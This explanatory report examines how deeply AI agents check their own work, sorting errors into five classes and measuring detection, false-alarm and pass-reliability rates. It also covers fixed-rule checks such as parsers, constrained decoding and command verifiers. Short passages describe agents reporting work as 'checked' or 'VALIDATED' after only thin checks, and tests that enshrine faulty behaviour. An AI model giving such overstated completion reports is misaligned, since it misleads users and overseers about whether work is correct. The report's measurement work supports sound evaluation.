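# AI agents reviewing their own work: how deep the check goes and which errors it catches

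## What self-review is and what makes it deep or shallow

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, and reading the results. Self-review is any check of the work by the agent that produced it, or by another run of the same model. Agents that write software, query databases or prepare documents normally finish with a message that the job is done. If the message says the work was "checked", the agent may have recalculated everything from the original records or only run a single command to confirm that a file exists, and readers can't tell which from that word alone. The depth of a review depends on what it compares the work with, who makes the comparison and how much effort goes into it.

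### From the request to "done"

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program puts the user's request, instructions and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The cycle ends when the model returns a message and no further tool call, and control goes back to the user. Bolin describes the work as then complete "from the agent's perspective".

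Nothing in this cycle forces the model to check its work. It can write a file and announce success in the next message. If it does check, it uses the same kind of tool calls it used to do the work. ReAct is the common design in which a model alternates a written thought with an action. Afoud and Wu (2026) point out in *VReAct* that under ReAct, the same model picks the strategy, chooses and formats each action, and judges whether the result is good enough. No component outside the loop can reject the loop's output.

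Agents also correct many of their errors during a task. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent using Delta Air Lines' website that clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It recognised the problem one step later and eventually reopened the site to resume the query. Of 1,403 errors in the runs collected for the paper, agents recovered from 725 without help. In 172 of those cases, the record contains no identifiable point where the agent recognised the error.

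An agent can review its work as a whole only after it has produced a complete version. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, therefore look for the candidate, the first complete version that the agent could hand in as it stands. In one run, which they print in full, the agent had to finish and compile a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer. The agent produced a candidate by filling the two gaps in the proof, but the candidate was wrong. When the agent compiled it, the compiler stopped at line 13 because two expressions did not match. The agent traced the failure to a rewriting step that it had applied in the wrong direction, replaced the step, compiled again without errors, confirmed that the output file existed and declared the task complete. The official grader accepted the result.

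Agents now run some check of this sort after nearly every candidate, but the standard for what counts as a check is low. Luo and colleagues exclude a bare statement that the work looks correct, but they count a command that shows the output file exists as a check of that one property. The Coq run was also easy to check, because the task was to make a proof compile and the compiler was available. Even so, the compiler would also have accepted a valid proof of an easier theorem.

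### Five classes of error

Most office work has no equivalent of a compiler to catch some errors automatically. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its bookkeeping and asks for a list of June's unpaid invoices in euros, oldest first, with a draft reminder to each customer, leaving out customers with an open dispute. The agent writes a script that builds the list as a comma-separated file, then drafts the letters, making five errors in the process.

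One customer is called Holt, Berg & Co. The comma splits the name across two columns and shifts the rest of the row one column to the right. This is a *format error*, meaning that the output breaks a rule of form, such as syntax, file layout or data type. In some kinds of work these errors have almost disappeared. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports syntax errors in 27% of GPT-4's attempts to write the annotations a verifier needs to prove a program correct, compared with 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

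The script also stops at an invoice that has no due date, so it leaves the later invoices off the list. This is an *execution error*, meaning that the output is well formed but fails when someone runs or uses it. Such failures tend to be easy to notice, provided the agent runs the script on data that includes an invoice with no due date.

The script converts the dollar invoices at today's exchange rate, but company policy requires the rate on the invoice date. If a euro cost $1.10 on that date and costs $1.15 today, an invoice for $11,000 appears as €9,565 when it should be €10,000. The number looks reasonable, but it is a *semantic error*, which is a wrong result from something that runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, observes that a single action can likewise have a plausible but incorrect effect without raising an error.

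Customers with an open dispute also receive reminders, although the request excluded them. Their invoices may be real, the amounts right and the letters well written. This is a *goal error*, in which the agent correctly does something other than what the user asked for, or only part of it. Software engineers have long distinguished between checking that a product was built correctly and checking that it was the right product to build, and goal errors fall under the second check.

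Finally, customers with foreign names get harsher letters. When both are three weeks late, a customer called Miller gets a friendly reminder and a customer called Yılmaz gets a threat of legal action. This is a *bias error*, which means treating people, groups or evidence unequally without good reason. It is awkward for a reviewer because the fault is the difference between the letters, and either one might pass if read alone, since a firm reminder is legitimate.

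An error in one class can look like an error in another. The stray comma, for example, may cause a wrong total when somebody loads the file into a spreadsheet, which would look like a semantic error. Classifying errors by cause is more useful than classifying them by symptom, because the cause determines which comparison would have exposed the error.

### Three parts of depth

Words such as "thorough" cover several things that can vary separately. The least visible is what the review compares the work with. For the euro amounts, the agent could check against its own account of how it converted them, a second run of the same script, the wording of the request, or the finance department's written policy. The policy is an outside reference, meaning a standard of correctness that the agent did not create.

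Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, argue for asking about this before anything else. They reviewed 83 studies in which language models judge whether software behaves correctly, or write the tests that judge it, and asked what one would point to in defending each verdict. They distinguish seven answers:

- a written description of the intended behaviour
- the current code or its existing tests
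- a separate implementation
- an earlier version of the program
- criteria that a person supplies for the occasion
- the mere absence of crashes and malformed output
- the model's own knowledge

Mughal and Bilal's running example is a function that identifies leap years. A test asserting that 1900 was not a leap year may come from a written rule or from something the model learned in training, and the test itself doesn't show which. The main authority was a written description in 35 of the studies and the model's own knowledge in 17. Mughal and Bilal warn that a verdict resting only on the model's knowledge can be wrong with no sign that it is. They rank the sources on conceptual grounds, without measuring error rates, and concede that a defective specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested program. Their scheme still suggests a good first question for an agent that reports success,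 which is what it checked its work against.

The comparison may be made by the agent that did the work, with the whole conversation still in its prompt, or by another run of the same model in a fresh context, where it sees the work but not the conversation that produced it. The agent may also hand the comparison to a fixed program, such as a compiler or a script that counts columns. Mughal and Bilal found that the method of reaching a verdict does not determine the authority behind it. "LLM as a judge", a common label for a model that grades output, describes only the method, since the model may be grading against a specification or against nothing but its training. Fixed programs give the same answer every time but, as Afoud and Wu observe, they miss any error their rule does not cover. A rule that every row must have six fields will catch the extra comma in "Holt, Berg & Co." but not a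 wrong exchange rate.

Effort covers the number of checks, the rounds of revision, the length of the model's reasoning and the total cost. It is the easiest part to increase, since a user can tell the agent to check again.

A favourable verdict may rest on very little checking. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026) includes a sample report from an agent that validates generated code. The report's status line reads "VALIDATED", and its list of issues is empty. The syntax and data layout checks are marked true, but the runtime check, which the system performs only when sample data is available, is marked false. Someone who reads only the status line cannot tell whether the program has ever run.

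We keep the three parts separate because effort can be mistaken for the other two but can't replace them. An agent could spend an hour on the invoice list, recompute every dollar amount five times and get the same figures each time, because every recomputation uses today's rate. These checks only compare the result with the assumption that produced it. A fresh run of the same model might well make the same assumption, but a person who checked one invoice against the policy would find the error in a minute.

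There is some evidence that this happens outside invented examples. Tests that a model writes tend to record what a program does, whether or not that is correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which such tests detected 25% of faults, but only about 14% when the model had written them from faulty code. *Vestrum* (2026), a study that searched for better software to put around agents, lists the self-checks it tried and dropped. One had the agent grade its own work requirement by requirement, which gained two tasks but brought new losses. Another added self-graded probes before each edit and made no difference to the result. One check that the study kept compared the agent's notes with extracts from the source material and a log of its actions. This development record covers several kinds of task, so it is suggestive at best, but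 it fits the idea that more checking against the agent's own judgement adds little.

More effort can still help. *ClawLoop* (2026) describes an agent that prepared revenue figures by category and then audited their sort order. The audit flagged a violation among categories with identical medians. On a closer look, the agent found that the output was correct and the fault was in its own checking script, which rejected equal medians instead of testing whether the tied categories were in alphabetical order. An agent that stopped a step earlier might have "repaired" the correct output. The extra work helped here because there was a definite rule for ties to check against. Longer work can also change what the agent compares its output with, since it may come across the policy file. The parts of depth therefore tend to change together in practice, and an experiment that changes only one of them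 is more useful than several that change everything at once.

### Where self-revision came from

Two papers from March 2023 made self-revision a standard technique. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while accuracy on maths problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The comments were the weak point in maths, with ChatGPT commenting that everything looked good in 94% of cases. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents, which wrote a short reflection after a failed attempt and kept it in memory for the next one. The signal that an attempt had failed came from several sources, including fixed rules, the model's own judgement and tests it had written. On one set of factual questions,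 the signal came from comparing the agent's answer with the correct one, which an agent doing real work does not have.

In *CRITIC* (May 2023), Gou, Shao and colleagues had the model base its comments on tool results, using a search engine for facts and a code interpreter for calculations. They also tested the same prompts without tools, so almost the only change was what the work was compared with. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's exact-match score rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with search, and to 55.2% when the model had to supply the evidence itself. The interpreter made less difference on grade-school maths, where scores rose 5.7 points with it and 4.5 without. In the same year, Huang and colleagues reported that models failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

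### The question about depth

These results don't settle whether deeper review catches more errors of every class or whether each kind of comparison catches only certain classes. In the first case, more review of any kind would raise the chance of finding each of the five errors in the invoice job, and a buyer would only have to decide how much review to pay for. In the second, each comparison would miss some errors however long it went on. Checking the file layout would find the stray comma but never the exchange rate error. Checking against the policy document would find the exchange rate error but not the problem with the letters' tone, and a reviewer would notice the harsher reminders only by comparing the letters side by side.

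## How to measure what a review catches

To choose between those two possibilities, we need to know whether each candidate was correct and what the agent reported in its review. The agent's closing message tells us only what it reported. Evidence of correctness has to come from a source the agent cannot consult, such as an expert's grade or a hidden test.

### Four outcomes and five rates

Suppose an agent does the invoice job 100 times. An accountant grades the first complete list from each run, without telling the agent, and finds 40 wrong and 60 correct. When the agent reviews its lists, it reports an error in 24 of the wrong ones and 6 of the correct ones.

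| | Review reports an error | Review passes the list |
|---|---|---|
| 40 wrong lists | 24 detected errors | 16 missed errors |
| 60 correct lists | 6 false alarms | 54 correct passes |

These counts give four rates. The repair rate also requires grading the finished list. In this example, the agent ends with a correct list in 12 of the 24 cases where it detected an error.

| Rate | Formula | Invoice example |
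|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | detected errors ÷ wrong candidates | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% |
| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ correct candidates | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% |
| Precision of error reports | detected errors ÷ all error reports | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |
| Pass reliability | correct passes ÷ all passes | 54 ÷ 70 = 77% |
| Repair rate | detected errors that end in a correct result ÷ detected errors | 12 ÷ 24 = 50% |

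A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer that rejects everything detects every error. Youden's J is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. It is 0.50 in the invoice example, and zero for a reviewer whose verdicts don't depend on whether the work is correct. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models judge 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven of the models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but they also rejected 41–58% of the correct code. None of the ten had a J above 0.15.

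Someone who receives the message "all checks passed" needs to know the pass reliability, meaning how often work that passes is correct. This is easy to misjudge because it depends on both the reviewer and how much of the work was wrong to begin with.

### Ten agents at the command line

Luo and colleagues measured these rates for ten models on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each model attempted every task three times, which gave 2,669 records after one run went missing. Three language models read each record and marked the command that produced the first candidate. The researchers then restarted the task in a fresh environment, replayed the recorded commands up to that point and ran the official grader on the result. The replay gave a valid grade in 98% of the cases they tried.

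On average, the agents checked 99.53% of their candidates. They found an error in 61.43% of the wrong ones, and 92.65% of their error reports were correct. Of the correct candidates, 90.25% passed the check, but only 51.52% of all candidates that passed were correct. The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points between first candidate and final result, from 31.93% to 57.34%, with gains for individual models ranging from 14.6 to 36.5 points.

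Because 68% of the candidates were wrong to begin with, a reviewer that called every one of them wrong would be correct 68% of the time, which makes the 92.65% less impressive than it sounds. A pass raised the chance that a candidate was correct from about a third to about a half. That makes a pass useful evidence, but not enough to justify releasing the work.

Under the labelling rules, an error counts as detected if a check's output shows it, even if the agent overlooks it, so some of the failed repairs may be errors the agent never noticed. Even confirming that a file exists counts as a check, so the 51.52% is an average over thin and thorough checks. The labels cover only the first round of checking, up to the first repair.

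The labels are imperfect. The three labelling models scored between 77% and 87% against 20 runs whose labels people had reviewed and corrected. All three agreed on the position of the candidate in 74% of runs. GLM-5.2, one of the three, was also among the ten agents studied, although the other two could outvote it. All the runs used one agent framework, Terminus-2, which gives the model a terminal but no instruction to verify anything. A different framework might produce more or better checks.

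Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, found that an agent's passing tests were even weaker evidence of correct code. Ten coding agents built 73 software features in successive stages, with hidden tests after each stage. The agent's own last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. The new behaviour passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so the agent's passing tests gave almost no information about whether the new behaviour was correct.

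Timing probably explains part of the contrast. Luo and colleagues graded the first candidate, before any repair. Wang and colleagues graded at the end of the stage, when the agents had already fixed much of what their tests could detect and most of the remaining errors were ones those tests could not detect. A pass reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing when it was measured.

### Why better detection can come with a less reliable pass

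Two of the ten agents in the terminal study, GPT-5.5 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B, show how much detection and pass reliability can differ. GPT-5.5 tied with Opus-4.8 for the highest initial accuracy, and Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest.

| Luo and colleagues' figures | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| First candidates that are correct | 49.24% | 12.02% |
| Wrong candidates detected | 49.60% | 69.75% |
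| Correct candidates passed | 91.54% | 92.59% |
| Error reports that are correct | 86.93% | 98.69% |
| Pass reliability | 64.21% | 29.75% |
| Detected errors repaired | 75.46% | 23.65% |
| Final accuracy | 78.65% | 26.60% |

Out of 1,000 candidates from GPT-5.5, about 492 are correct. The review passes 451 of these and 256 of the 508 wrong ones, so 64% of its 707 passes are right. Qwen3.5-9B has only 120 correct candidates per 1,000, and its review passes 111 of them. It detects a much larger share of its errors, but it still passes 266 of the 880 wrong candidates, so just under 30% of its 377 passes are right. The two reviews pass almost the same number of wrong candidates, but GPT-5.5's passes are more reliable because they include about four times as many correct ones.

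With *a* for initial accuracy, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the general formula is:

pass reliability = *a*(1 − *f*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)]

Judged only by its rates of detection and correct passing, Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller model, reviews better than GPT-5.5. If its rates applied to GPT-5.5's candidates, the formula would give a pass reliability of about 75%. GPT-5.5's rates applied to Qwen3.5-9B's candidates would give about 20%.

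The swap assumes that both agents' errors are equally easy to see, but they may not be. The four agents with the best first candidates detected 49–58% of their errors, while the six Qwen models, whose first candidates were all worse, detected 63–72%. Stronger agents may avoid the obvious mistakes and be left with the subtle ones, though this is an inference that Luo and colleagues did not test. Since the weaker agents all come from one model family, a shared way of checking would explain the pattern equally well. To find out, one could give a single reviewer both groups' wrong candidates on the same tasks.

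A given agent's pass also becomes less reliable as the work gets harder. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, when the previous stage was correct, 71.3% of stages that ended on a passing self-test were correct, compared with 70.2% of all stages. When the previous stage was incorrect, the figures were 24.5% and 22.6%. Nearly all of the difference between the two cases came from whether the earlier code was correct.

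### From the rates to final accuracy

A review improves the result only if the agent repairs what it finds and leaves correct work alone. Let *r* be the repair rate and *b* the breakage rate, the share of false alarms after which the agent turns a correct candidate into a wrong one. A share *a* of candidates starts out correct. Among the other 1 − *a*, the review detects a share *d* and the agent repairs a share *r* of those, which adds (1 − *a*)*dr*. Among the correct candidates, the review wrongly flags a share *f* and the agent breaks a share *b* of those, which removes *afb*. Candidates that pass stay as they are, so:

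final accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*dr* − *afb*

If the agent in the invoice example breaks 3 of the 6 lists it wrongly flagged, final accuracy is 0.60 + (0.40 × 0.60 × 0.50) − (0.60 × 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.60 + 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.69. The review raises the number of correct lists from 60 to 69. If the agent started at 95% accuracy with the same rates, final accuracy would be 0.95 + 0.015 − 0.0475, or about 92%, and the company would do better without the review.

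*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same identity with fewer terms. It replaces the product *dr* with a recovery rate, the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects, and *fb* with a harm rate, the share of correct answers that a revision spoils. Two of its cases have the same recovery rate, 35.0%, but opposite results. On grade-school maths, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 381 answers and spoiled 44, a gain of 25.5 points. On yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 and spoiled 159, a loss of 1.1 points. The larger model had the lower harm rate, 5.4% against 19.1%, but it started with 89% of its answers correct, compared with 17% for the smaller model, so it had far more correct answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct.

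Review stops improving accuracy when the two terms cancel, at an initial accuracy of *dr* ÷ (*dr* + *fb*). With the invoice figures, that is 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that repeated rounds with constant rates converge on this value. A second round would raise the invoice lists' accuracy from 69% to about 75%, and further rounds would not raise it past 86%.

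Constant rates are an optimistic assumption, because a reviewer that misses an error once will often miss it again. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked three commercial models to judge modules of circuit code five times each. Each model's five verdicts were identical for 93–94% of the modules.

Luo and colleagues do not report the breakage rate, *b*, that the accuracy formula requires, but Cuadron and Gupta provide a rough substitute. They rejected correct submissions at random, and about 98% of the resulting repair rounds left the work correct, which puts *b* near 2%. The last term of the formula is then below a tenth of a point for both agents in the table, so it can be ignored here. False alarms still add up over long jobs. Over chains of twenty requests, rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by up to 2 points, and rejecting half of them erased most of the gain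 from feedback.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the formula gives 26.5%, and the reported final accuracy is 26.6%. For GPT-5.5, it gives 68%, about ten points below the reported 78.65%, probably because the labels cover only the first round of checking. GPT-5.5 probably later found errors that its first checks missed, and a gap that size would mean it corrected roughly four in ten of them. The study's detection rates therefore describe only the first round, and for a strong agent they can be well below the share of errors caught over the whole session.

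### Measuring one's own agent

Published rates are a poor guide to how a particular agent will perform on a particular job. The twelve reviewers in Mahmud's experiment tended to be too suspicious. Together they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times, and eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of faulty modules. Most of Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers tended instead to accept wrong code. The source of the errors may partly explain the difference. Most of Mahmud's faulty modules came from an older family of code generators, whereas Cuadron and Gupta used code that current agents had submitted as finished, so its errors had already got past the agents' own checks.

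A company that wants its own figures can give the agent past jobs with known results and withhold those results from it. It can then save and grade two copies of the work, the agent's first candidate and its final version. Without the first copy, the company can't distinguish an agent that rarely errs from one that errs often but repairs its errors well. If the agent does each job several times, it will usually get some attempts right and others wrong, so a reviewer can be given a correct and an incorrect version of the same job. The reviewer can't score well on such pairs by rejecting whatever looks difficult. Cuadron and Gupta built their test this way, pairing each wrong implementation with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request.

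The grader needs checking too. Cuadron and Gupta released a chain of requests only if the original developers' code passed every hidden test in it. Mahmud inspected the failures in a set of 120 circuit designs and found six supposedly faulty modules that behaved the same as the correct version and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses.

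Natural errors, the ones the agent makes by itself, take time to collect. Planting errors in correct work and counting how many the review finds is faster. Mahmud compared the two methods on 42 designs for which both a natural and a planted error existed. The planted errors were single changes, such as a swapped operator. Across twelve models, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural errors and 9 of 504 planted ones, while the false alarm rate barely changed. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, whereas a model's own error is in code that the model wrote to look right.

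Planted errors can also be too hard to spot. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid programmers inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and checked that a model reviewer missed each one in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to spot than the natural ones in a second test set. But the second set contained only errors that somebody had already noticed, so it left out the best-hidden ones. A company's collection of errors from customer complaints would have the same gap. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted and natural bugs among their main limitations.

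Models may recognise planted errors far more often than natural ones, even when the two closely match. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to recognise errors planted in worked solutions. In multiplication, at least 95% of the natural errors they sampled also appeared, digit for digit, among the planted ones. Yet one model recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors and only 20% of natural ones. On small Sudoku puzzles, another recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. These were toy tasks and models of about a billion parameters, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current agents. Results also depend on whose work contains the planted error, since *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often miss errors in their own output that they would catch in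 someone else's. Planted errors are therefore a weak basis for estimating how many real errors a review will find. They are most useful for comparing two versions of a review or for testing an error too rare to wait for.

A detection should count only if the review identifies the real fault, because an agent that acts on a false explanation will repair the wrong thing. One of Mahmud's reviewers, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

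Measuring how deep a review goes also requires a separate detection rate for each class of error, because a single overall rate would hide the differences. Wang and colleagues looked at 239 stages in which the agent had started from sound code, tested every stated requirement and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these stages, and a missed case or partial implementation for 24.3%. In this report's terms, most of these failures were semantic or goal errors. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 249 failed runs by what went wrong in the self-check, using written category definitions and three judges.

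Splitting the results makes each sample smaller. A detection rate of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way when measured on 100 wrong candidates, and about 21 points when measured on 20. For bias errors, the item to grade is a pair of outputs, such as two reminder letters that differ only in the customer's name.

If a language model does the grading, its mistakes distort every rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a correction that uses a sample graded by people as well. Let *s* be the share of wrong items that the model rejects and *t* the share of correct items that it accepts:

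true share correct = (share the model accepts + *s* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *t* − 1)

If a judge rejects 70% of wrong work (*s* = 0.70) and accepts 90% of correct work (*t* = 0.90), and it accepts 60% of the work overall, then 50% of the work is correct. In one of the cases that Lee and colleagues calculate for such a judge, about 200 human-graded items make the 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points. The correction divides by Youden's J, so for a judge like Cuadron and Gupta's best reviewer, with a J of 0.15, it multiplies any sampling error in the acceptance share almost sevenfold. It would be easier to have people grade that work directly.

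## Checking format, syntax and commands with fixed rules

A language model makes mistakes when it grades work, but a fixed program can check for errors of form instead. The program compares the output with a rule, which takes almost no compute.

### What each tool compares

| Tool | What it compares the output with | An error it finds | An error it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The grammar of the language | A surplus closing bracket | A name that the program never defines |
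| Type checker | The declared type of each value and function | Text where a function needs a number | The wrong number |
| Linter or static analyzer | A list of patterns that often mean trouble | An import that nothing uses | A fault that matches no pattern |
| Schema validator | A description of the fields and data types a file must contain | A price stored as text | The wrong price |

How many errors a check catches depends on the rules it applies. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. An unfinished line is about to pass a number to a function that expects text, and four of the five continuations shown are wrong. A parser rejects only the one that puts a semicolon inside the open bracket. A type checker also rejects an undefined name, an attempt to call the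 number as if it were a function, and the number passed unchanged. It accepts only the continuation that first converts the number to text. In the paper's experiments, 94% of compilation errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

A parser can check syntax exactly because its rules define what counts as valid syntax. If Python's own parser rejects a file, Python can't run it. Linter warnings are less conclusive because a suspicious pattern may be harmless in a particular program.

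Language models are less reliable than a parser at checking syntax. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, Fetanat (2026) used Qwen-2.5-72B as a judge to grade answers to coding problems without running them. Two trained versions of a smaller model had begun to write mostly invalid Python, usually with an extra or mismatched closing bracket, and the judge approved 60.56% of one version's invalid answers. None of the study's 70,239 invalid answers passed the tests. A newer judge might do better, but a parser gets every case right with a tiny fraction of the compute.

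### Allowing only well-formed output

Software can also apply a rule while the model is writing. A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing each at random according to its probability. In constrained decoding, a program accepts a proposed token only if the text with that token added could still be completed into valid output. Otherwise, the program sets the token's probability to zero and draws again. The model can stop only when the whole text is valid. An ordinary parser can't test the tokens this way because it would reject every unfinished file.

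Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding with five small models on 14 tasks that required data in a set format. Without the constraint, between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs were valid. With it, all of them were. The constraint sometimes corrected the content too. For example, a model that had written a price as text with a dollar sign now had to write a number. But valid outputs could still be wrong. On a task that needed a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search, which the schema allowed. Another model requested both and got full marks, even though its email read only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

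The rule also has to be complete, or it can reject valid programs. Mündler and colleagues found that type constraints more than halved compilation errors and slightly raised the share of programs that worked. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, repeated the experiment on the same six models and found that the constraint usually lowered the share of working programs. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. The type checker covered only part of TypeScript, so it rejected some valid programs, such as ones that refer to a function defined further down. The model then produced unlikely text until it ran out of time or tokens. Constraining the models with a complete set of syntax rules did help, most of all for the smallest model.

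Similarly, commercial services support only part of the language used to write schemas. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that turning on these services' structured-output modes reduced the Claude models' valid results from 12–15 out of 35 documents to 5.

### Checking a command before it runs

The best time to check an action is before it takes effect. Althoubi tested this on 9,930 shell commands for 482 installed tools. The 1,986 valid commands came from human-written cheat sheets. The rest fell into four groups of 1,986, each with a different fault: a program that does not exist, malformed syntax, an invalid long option (such as a made-up `--fast`) or an invalid short one.

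The verifier passes the command to the shell's own parser, checks whether the program is installed, and compares each option with a list extracted from the tool's help text. Once it has that list, checking a typical command takes under three milliseconds. Together, the three checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands, with a false alarm rate of 10.0%.

The syntax and program checks caught every error of their own kind and raised no false alarms. Those errors make up half of the invalid commands only because Althoubi made the four groups equal in size. The option check caught 91.6% of the errors in its two groups and caused all 198 false alarms. Each false alarm involved a real option that the verifier had failed to extract from the help text. As with the TypeScript rules, the comparison went wrong because the reference was incomplete.

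Four in five commands in this benchmark are invalid, far more than a competent agent would write. If an agent got 50 commands in 1,000 wrong, the verifier would, at the same rates, flag about 48 of them and 95 valid ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. Althoubi's solution is to block a command only if it fails the syntax or program check, and to treat a doubtful option as a warning. Ignoring the most ambiguous style of option also cut the false alarm rate to 7.0% without missing any more invalid commands, but the benchmark contained no invalid options in that style.

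The faults are artificial too. Althoubi tested only 42 commands written by a Claude model, all of them valid, so we can't tell from the study how many of an agent's real mistakes these checks would catch. The zero false alarm rate may not hold in use, because the program lookup misses shortcuts that users define themselves. A well-formed command that deletes the wrong folder still passes all three checks.

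### Edits that land in the wrong place

When an agent uses an invalid option, it usually gets an error message and can try again. But some actions go wrong without an error message. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but something adds a line near the top before the edit is applied. The edit overwrites the wrong lines and the tool reports success. Althoubi calls this a *silent failure*, meaning that an action takes effect, but not as intended, and nothing signals an error.

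To measure silent failures, Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and specified the correct final file for each edit in advance. Althoubi wrote each edit in several formats and, in most trials, changed the original file's indentation or shifted its lines. An edit could then succeed, fail with an error or fail silently.

| How the edit identifies its place | State of the file | Correct | Silent failure |
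|---|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | Shifted by one line | 0% | 99.1% |
| Function name | Unchanged | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Quoted code, exact match | Altered | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | Altered | 97.7% | 2.3% |

If an edit specifies its location by line number, it is applied to whatever is on that line, even if the code there has changed. A function name can match two functions, which is why those edits went wrong even in unchanged files. Quoted code matches only if it is still in the file, so exact matching either finds the right place or returns an error. Approximate matching recovers most of the edits that exact matching rejects, but it is riskier for changes in several places at once, where 39.3% failed silently.

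Althoubi's own tool refuses any edit whose target is ambiguous. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but on altered files it applied only 51% of the single-place edits, against 98% for approximate matching. After a refused edit, the agent normally just has to try again, whereas a silent error may stay in the file for good. Approximate matching may still be the better choice where tests or a reviewer will check the result anyway.

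*To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) reports that models are poor at giving exact line numbers, even when the code they see is numbered. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) requires each edit to quote at least one line it deletes, in addition to giving line numbers. Preliminary experiments with this rule showed fewer off-by-one line numbers.

Another safeguard is to detect when something else has changed a file since the agent read it. The software around the agent in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) does this by keeping a fingerprint of each file the agent reads. It also runs a linter or a syntax check after every edit to a Python file and adds the findings to the tool's reply. This check would catch the misplaced edits in Althoubi's experiment that leave broken code, but it would miss an edit that replaces one valid line with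 another.

### The decline of syntax errors

Format errors used to make up a large share of failures. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* tested models on writing annotations for 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. Syntax errors fell from 27% with GPT-4 to 1% with Claude Opus 4.5 across all attempts, including repairs. These figures count type errors and unknown names as syntax errors. But annotations with valid syntax could still be wrong. When Opus 4.5 had a single attempt and no feedback, the checker accepted its annotations for only 46.4% of the programs.

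Other kinds of output show the same gap between form and content. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) categorized 500 failures from five frontier models that were asked to write whole classes, which are larger units of code than functions. Only 0.6% were syntax errors, while 56.2% were logic errors and 38.0% came from missing or broken links to other parts of the code.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) asked models to extract facts from text into a given schema. GPT-5.4's output fitted the schema in 99.97% of cases, but all the values were correct in only 48.6%. The scoring is strict, since "United States" counts as wrong where the answer is "American", but some errors were plainly factual. In a related test on meeting transcripts, one model gave a product's target age as 25 to 35 when the correct answer was 15 to 35. The company behind the benchmark sells one of the ranked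 models.

The decline depends on the model having seen enough of the language. In *CangjieBench* (2026), which tests a little-used programming language, GPT-5 failed mostly by using syntax from other languages. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 almost never produced valid code in the rarest languages. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) found that even in Dafny, two open-weight OpenAI models made syntax errors in most attempts when the prompt gave no supporting context. A company with its own file format or scripting language should therefore expect a higher rate of format errors than the headline figures.

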